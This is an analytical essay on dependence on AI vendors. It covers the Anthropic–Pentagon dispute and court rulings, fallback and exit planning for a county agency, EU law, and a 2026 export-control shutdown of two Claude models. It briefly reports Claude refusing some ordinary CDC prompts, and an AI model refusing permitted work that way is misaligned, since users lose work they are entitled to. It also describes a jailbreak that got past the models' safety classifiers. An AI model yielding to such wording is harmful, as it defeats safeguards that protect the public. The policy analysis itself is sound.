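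In 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). There is no sign that anyone aimed the refusals at the agency. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Restrictions can also serve the vendor's own interests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for machine-learning research, the kind of work its competitors do. It later switched to a less controversial method.

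Blocking software sits outside the model, but the model itself can also refuse, because training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. To change those responses, the vendor trains a new version, which takes effect when customers switch to it. Some customers request a version by its date and keep it until the vendor retires it. Others request the latest version and receive the vendor's changes automatically. The county could rerun its 400 cuts on each new version and compare the results before adopting it. But tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they could miss a refusal that appears in rare circumstances.

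Letting a licence lapse is the slowest and most predictable method. Some software checks for a valid licence and stops when the licence expires. A bare copy of a model's weights has no such check and would keep working, although the customer would no longer have the right to use it. Until it expires, a licence also limits what a customer may do with its copy. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it intellectual-property rights before it can modify and upgrade military AI systems, with or without their help. A customer without those rights can keep an old model running but depends on the vendor for a better one. The Pentagon published a guide to obtaining such rights in August 2025 and was in dispute with Anthropic within five months.

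### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov, on other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the military's terms permitted work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two remaining prohibitions were on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

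These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see how the military used the model or block a forbidden use, so its practical remedy for a breach was to make a legal complaint or end the relationship. For about two years the government did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

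In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons restriction by arguing that Claude could not yet do the work reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance restriction partly by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The objection that nobody elected Anthropic's managers has more force against the surveillance argument, because a vendor is well placed to judge its model's weaknesses but has no special standing to say where the law falls short. Amodei also offered, more than once, to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

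Pete Hegseth, who heads the renamed Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's capabilities and said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the military. Anthropic had until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

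On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that by restricting lawful operations, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a system it could not inspect, controlled by a hostile party.

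Michael had two episodes in mind. In the first, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. In the second, by Michael's account, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

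The telephone call is the best evidence for the government's fear. A commander who needs a company's permission during an operation can be refused, even if the company has no way to switch the system off. But the proposal would have loosened limits that otherwise had no exceptions. The Pentagon could have asked for exceptions that its own lawyers would approve and that it would report to Anthropic afterwards.

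Anthropic replied that it had no means of stopping anything, arguing that it has no access to Claude once the military has deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). According to evidence before the district court, Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot then change that copy or shut it down. The copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

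The government offered no evidence against this, and its account changed. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration covered only the danger from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". By the summer, both sides were arguing about the next model.

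### Two designations and two rulings

Two courts ruled because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review designations under the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older law, section 3252, is aimed at an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. The 2018 act instead refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product.

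On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco set aside the designation under the older law. She read that law as aimed at covert acts, such as inserting malicious code into a system, rather than open disputes about a contract. Many of the military's technology suppliers could hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

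She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the law's safeguards. The Secretary must decide that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth had only repeated the law's wording. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company. He had both a stake in the negotiation and the power to declare the other side a danger, a conflict of interest that an independent assessor is meant to prevent.

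Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the constitutional protection of speech, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. An email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, counted against him. Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no statutory basis. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

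The D.C. Circuit had already shown more deference. In April it refused to suspend the newer designation during the case, weighing a company's financial loss against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation 2–1, in an opinion that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined.

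The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but thought them irrelevant, writing that whether a company is a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a vendor can manipulate a product by openly preventing it from doing something the customer wants. On less intrusive measures, the majority held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's uses of Claude.

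The two rulings are compatible on the definition, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of the older law. They differ more on notice. Lin would not assume that the procedural errors were harmless, because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind. The D.C. Circuit thought any lack of notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent its materials on 19 March, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth refused in June to reconsider. But an official who has already publicly announced a decision as final may be less open to an appeal.

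The D.C. Circuit and Lin also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because he had offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed. But government lawyers told Lin that the risk of secret changes to Claude would remain whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger. Anthropic's refusal explains well enough why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It does not explain why Hegseth forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military, a ban that was at issue only in Lin's case.

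### Control through the next version

Anthropic's claim that it had no kill switch did not persuade the majority, which held that the company controls Claude through the training of each new version. The Pentagon, it wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. A copy of Claude on a military network stays as it was on the day of delivery.
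2. AI improves quickly, so the military cannot rely on an old copy for long.
3. It must therefore keep installing new versions.
4. Only Anthropic can train a new version of Claude, and training determines what the model will refuse to do.
5. So Anthropic has continuing control over how the military's systems behave.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas's opinion later described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

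The argument is right that customers depend on the vendor, because a customer that needs the next model needs the company that trains it, even if the vendor cannot access the system running the current one. The government allowed six months for removing Claude, which suggests that losing it suddenly would have been disruptive.

The argument, though, establishes only slow and clumsy control. The military and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. If the tests reveal unwanted refusals, the Pentagon can keep the old version while it looks for another vendor, or switch to a standby system if it has one. Anthropic could not use a future version to stop an operation already under way. To interfere with a later one, it would have to guess months ahead what the military would ask of Claude and train Claude to refuse it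 in a way the tests missed. That would be sabotage, and Lin found no articulable reason to expect it.

An accidental failure is more plausible. Nobody can test a language model on every order it might receive, and one trained to avoid autonomous killing might refuse a legitimate task that resembles it. The government could have made this case in detail, but Lin noted that it had not explained in its record why testing would miss hidden biases. Any company's model may refuse unexpectedly, whether the vendor sets contractual limits or supplies it for all lawful uses.

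Thayer, who backs the Pentagon, agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he objects that she gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. A written limit creates less uncertainty than he suggests, because commanders know in advance what it forbids and can plan around it. A telephone call during an operation, or a vague limit that the vendor interprets case by case, would create much more.

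### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The 2018 law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, and Henderson took these to describe intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

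The wording also partly supports the majority. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law referred to an adversary, which shows that it wanted to cover more people. The change is weaker evidence that Congress wanted to cover honest conduct, because a trusted supplier can also commit sabotage.

Henderson was also concerned that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. The ruling could also discourage vendors from disclosing their limits, even though disclosure helps customers know what their systems will do. A vendor that writes its limits into the contract gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude it, while one that quietly trains the same refusals into its model may escape notice until the model refuses.

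The Pentagon did not need the label to stop using Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that it could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. That would have denied Anthropic an operational veto over the armed forces and left other suppliers free to state their limits. The government answered that ordinary procurement would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael never raised this in his memorandum, and that existing rules seemed to cover it.

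On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Both sides also agreed to put the government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

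For now, the surviving label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and bars contractors from using it on defence contracts, as MeriTalk described in April. Civilian agencies can still use it.

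## Fallbacks and exit terms that reduce dependence on one vendor

The Pentagon could exclude Claude because other companies were ready to sell it models. The county might have no other supplier. If its vendor suspends the account on Monday and nurses are setting care hours on Tuesday, the county loses a day. If nobody else can set them, the vendor can demand almost anything to restore the service. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and that this dependence falls when B can get what it needs elsewhere. With a good fallback, the vendor can still stop its model, but this interrupts the county's decisions rather than giving the vendor an operational veto over them.

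Easy switching also weakens halts that protect people. A customer that can change vendors quickly can ignore a vendor that stops it for a good reason. Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it on classified systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and later had to amend its agreements. If the next vendor had wanted no limits, Anthropic's limits would have ended with its contract. A limit that should bind every customer needs to be in law, because a vendor can enforce it only on customers who cannot switch.

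### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defense official told Defense One that this was partly because Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the military's cloud computing (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon's leaders grasped their dependence only after the January raid in Venezuela. He then looked for other suppliers and wanted them all on the same terms "because I need redundancy" (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, 2026).

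Early estimates of the time needed varied widely. Defense One's sources thought it would take at best three months and perhaps more than a year. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said just starting the transition would take over a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

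Hegseth's six-month deadline would have ended on 27 August, but the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit in a memo of 6 March, then restarted the count in a nearly identical memo of 2 April, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). On 10 September, 195 days after the ban, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). His figure is rough, and he is an official with a stake in the ban's success, but it suggests that the most pessimistic estimates were wrong.

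Installing another model took less time than getting security approval and replacing what staff had built around Claude. A source close to Palantir, whose software carries Claude on military networks, called the installation simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, contained prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool, and a source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Some staff also delayed the switch because they preferred Claude or expected a settlement.

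People also had to relearn their work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias (trusting a machine too much) early in the change. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would keep checking for those mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Some uses of Claude were hard to find because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor might not know that a program it used relied on Claude. Other uses were hard to give up, and the March memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). In June, the National Security Agency was still using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo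 on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

The Pentagon had a large advantage because Claude kept working throughout the switch. Commanders used it in the war with Iran while engineers prepared its successors. Even so, one official said staff were already searching some large datasets by hand in Excel. A customer that loses its model overnight has to do all of the model's work by hand until the replacement is ready. The county could probably switch faster than the Pentagon because it has no classified networks to certify, but it would still need weeks to test a new model on decisions about people's care.

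President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security drew on the dispute and ordered the rapid adoption of models from multiple vendors, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures accordingly, MeriTalk reported. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Under the memorandum, vendors also need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

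Avoiding dependence on one model is a sounder lesson than banning vendors from switching their models off. Michael himself said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals. A ban on switching off would not help if the model fell behind or the vendor went bankrupt. Read literally, it would also make a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault wait for permission to fix it.

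### Standby vendors, old versions and in-house models

A second vendor is useful only if the customer has done most of the switching work beforehand. The county would need a signed contract, security approval, a working connection and instructions tested on the second model. *First Take*, a note from the consultancy Gartner (Connaughton, Karalis and colleagues, 2026), recommends placing a layer of software between an organisation's programs and the model, so that staff can redirect requests without rewriting each program. This layer solves the connection problem but cannot make two models give the same answers. If the first model recommends 26 hours for the woman and the second recommends 31, her care depends on which company was online that week. Before it needs the standby, the county could send both models the roughly 250 assessments it handles each month and have nurses examine the large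 differences.

A standby can also defeat the purpose of a pause. If the vendor stopped its model because the agency's own ceiling on night-time care was causing wrong cuts, the standby would keep making those cuts. An automatic switch is sensible when a server fails, but when somebody has stopped the model because of harm, a person should find out why before the work moves to the standby.

Pinning, or staying on a fixed older version, protects the county from a new version that behaves differently. If the pinned version runs on the vendor's servers, the county still loses access to it if the vendor suspends the county's account or retires the version. A copy on the county's own network keeps working in both cases but gradually falls behind newer versions.

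With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the county could run the system itself, and the model's vendor could not switch it off. The county would have to buy or rent suitable processors, fix security flaws and test the model without a vendor's help. If it rented the processors, the cloud host could still shut the system down. An open-weight model may also be less capable than the one it replaces. That may not matter much for recommending care hours from a nurse's form, where a simple published formula might work as well. An open-weight model is a poor substitute for tasks where only the newest models are good enough.

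### Staff who can decide by hand

Deciding by hand is the only fallback that works when every model is unavailable, and an organisation can lose the ability to do it without noticing. The county assesses about 60 residents a week. If setting hours without the model takes three hours per resident, that is 180 hours of work a week, or roughly five full-time nurses. If the county kept only two nurses for this after buying the model, they could assess about 25 residents a week. The backlog would grow by about 35 a week and reach about 90 people after eighteen days, some of them just out of hospital.

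Skills can decline even if the staff remain. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop, because the doctors were not randomly assigned. Still, a county that plans to fall back on its nurses should have them decide a sample of cases each month without seeing the model's number, and should include those hours in the cost of the system.

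### What a contract can add

Four exit terms matter most to a customer that might lose its model. Advance notice gives the customer time to prepare. Nayara Energy said it got no notice from Microsoft. Requiring the vendor to state its reasons lets the customer fix the problem or dispute it. Phased withdrawal keeps existing work going while new work moves elsewhere, so the county could finish the files already open. Data return gives the customer its records, instructions and past recommendations in a form another system can read.

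Requiring the vendor to give long notice before stopping the model is dangerous if the model is hurting people. The county would do better to require several months' notice for commercial withdrawals but let the vendor stop at once for serious and imminent harm. After an emergency stop, the vendor would have to give written reasons within a day or so, and resume service or justify the halt within a fixed time. For the customer's own exit, Connaughton and colleagues advise securing a right to leave immediately and without penalty if a government designates the vendor a supply-chain risk.

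No contract can oblige a vendor to disobey a government order, and a bankrupt vendor may be unable to honour any promise. Even a solvent vendor may prefer paying capped damages to meeting its obligations. Contract terms therefore give a customer time to switch to a fallback, and they help little if the customer has not prepared one.

### What European law requires

Two European Union laws make some of these terms compulsory. Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act's rules on switching providers have applied to cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. That probably covers most hosted AI models, though the Act does not mention them. A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a switch. It must then help the customer move and keep the service running, normally for up to 30 days. If the provider can show that this deadline is technically unfeasible,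 it may take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period once. After that, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

Providers may charge no more than their costs for a switch, and nothing from 12 January 2027. They may still pass on the cost of data transfers to a customer that uses two services side by side, so keeping a standby service supplied with data will still cost money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter duties for many custom-made services under older contracts.

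The Data Act is much more help to a customer that wants to leave than to one whose vendor has cut it off. It also does not make the new service equivalent to the old one. The county's European counterpart could take its prompts and the model's past answers, but not the vendor's weights, which are a trade secret, so it would have to test the next model from the beginning.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter requirements, but only for banks, insurers and other financial firms. For technology that supports a critical or important function, a firm must have a documented and tested exit plan that identifies alternatives. Its contract must include a transition period in which the provider continues the service, which addresses abrupt withdrawal. Before signing, the firm must also assess concentration risk, including whether the provider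 would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on it, or on closely connected providers, for other services. Under DORA, the firm may still concentrate its work after weighing that risk.

European supervisors also oversee providers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named nineteen companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is AI models. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a listed provider's service until the provider has dealt with a risk. A bank therefore needs its exit plan as much when a supervisor orders a pause as when a vendor does.

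### Counting suppliers that share a model or a host

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. It ranges from near zero, with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, with one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, but they designed that threshold for mergers, not for one customer's purchases.

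Suppose the county buys four AI tools from four companies. The tool for care hours accounts for 40 percent of the county's AI spending, fraud checks for 30 percent, a telephone assistant for 20 percent and translation for 10 percent. The first two tools turn out to use the same underlying model, and all four run on one company's cloud.

| What the county counts | Shares (percent) | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
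|---|---|---|---|
| Companies it pays | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Underlying models | 70, 20, 10 | 5,400 | 1.9 |
| Cloud hosts | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

The last two rows are the better guide to who could halt the county's work. If the model's developer withdraws it, two tools stop together, even if different vendors sell them. The cloud host could stop all four tools. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services from many otherwise unrelated companies. The Pentagon could repeat this mistake by buying models from four laboratories and running them all on one cloud.

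To use the index this way, the county has to ask each supplier which model and host it relies on, and require it to report changes. Spending is also a crude weight. The translation tool costs little, but a resident who cannot read her letter may miss an appeal deadline, so the county might count affected decisions instead. A low index also does not mean that a fallback exists, because tools from different companies may do different jobs. The telephone assistant, for example, cannot set care hours.

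### What a standby is worth

The county can estimate how much to spend on a standby from the losses it would prevent. Suppose the county faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing its model for eighteen days, the length of time a government order kept two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and each day costs $50,000 in overtime and delayed work. The expected yearly loss is 0.10 × 18 × $50,000 = $90,000. A standby that always took over immediately would be worth that much a year. One that fails in half of these outages, perhaps because it shares a cloud host with the main model, would be worth $45,000.

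A more independent standby would be worth considerably more. If one on another host failed in only one event out of ten, it would be worth $81,000, so the county could pay up to $36,000 a year more for it than for the first standby. The first standby's value would fall to $30,000 if staff needed six days to bring it into use, because it would then save only twelve days in the events where it worked.

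These averages don't show that the county would lose $900,000 at once in a bad year. They also leave out what residents lose while they wait for care, which does not appear in the agency's accounts. A county that could not survive such a year, or that takes the residents' losses seriously, should pay more than the expected saving.

The figure of one failure in two covers all causes, but a standby from a different vendor works much better against some causes than others. It may be useless when the host that both vendors share fails, but work nearly every time when only the main vendor suspends the account. The standby can therefore protect the county better against a vendor's threat to cut off service than against outages in general.

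## Government orders to shut down an AI model

A standby from a second vendor also protects the county if a government orders the first vendor to stop, unless the order also covers the second vendor. A government can make a vendor withdraw a model from all its customers at once, whereas a vendor acting on its own usually suspends one customer at a time. In June 2026, for the first time, the United States used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. Six weeks later, two members of Congress proposed a permanent power to order shutdowns.

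### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are screening software that blocks anything resembling an attack.

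Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence "until further notice" to export either model or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

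Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not forbid to use them. Lutnick had decided whom to exclude, but the shutdown became worldwide because Anthropic could not apply that exclusion selectively in 90 minutes. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. That could narrow the effect of a future order, but only if Anthropic collects sensitive information about very many people whom no order concerns.

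The shutdown also affected people working to reduce the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the order hurt people who defend computer systems, because they find and repair flaws and test the repairs every day.

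### Two accounts of the danger

In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no technical details. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after the company refused.

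On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, saying the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company also denied that anyone had genuinely asked it to cooperate, CEPA reports. Anthropic later gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

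Anthropic ran these tests and had an interest in the result, but most of the models it named were already available to the public, so others could repeat the tests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong before and after the repair. If many other models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from that technique.

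A better argument for the order is that the jailbreak could have led to a more serious one, since only safeguards separate Fable 5's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself thinks that someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, this argument would justify halting any powerful model at any time. To single out Fable 5, the government needed evidence that this particular jailbreak was likely to lead to a more serious one, and it has published none. The argument also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only partners chosen by Anthropic could use.

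The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Hegseth, who had already shut Anthropic out of military work, celebrated the order. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his own criticism does not depend on it. Amazon's motives are also unclear, because it competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and rents it computing power. An independent test of the jailbreak would have been more useful than guessing at motives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

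### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering all foreigners worldwide was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

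Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with relying on the two provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A larger difficulty is that export controls require an export. When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on the server and only an answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Inside the United States, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user sees neither the code nor the weights, and the department explained in 2016 that potential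 access to a technology is not a release. The House of Representatives apparently saw a gap in the law as well. Rozenshtein points out that in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

The government could answer that access to a model lets a rival copy some of its abilities. In distillation, the rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which an answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop something on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory seems stronger, but it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, whereas the letter restricted the models as a whole. The weights are the clearest case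 of controlled technology. A rule covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have excluded Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including some needed to repair the flaw.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that no statute could support the order. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear authorisation from Congress for actions of vast economic or political importance. Rasser notes that the Supreme Court had used that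 doctrine in February to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs.

A vendor in Anthropic's position has good reason not to sue, because it needs the Commerce Department's goodwill to get its product back. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. That leaves customers to bring the challenge, and their case is difficult. Congress exempted most decisions under the export-control law from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so a customer has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. When a pause ends before a court rules on it, the department can send the same kind of letter again.

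### How the models came back

The Commerce Department restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained blocked. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the department could identify everyone who would use it. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

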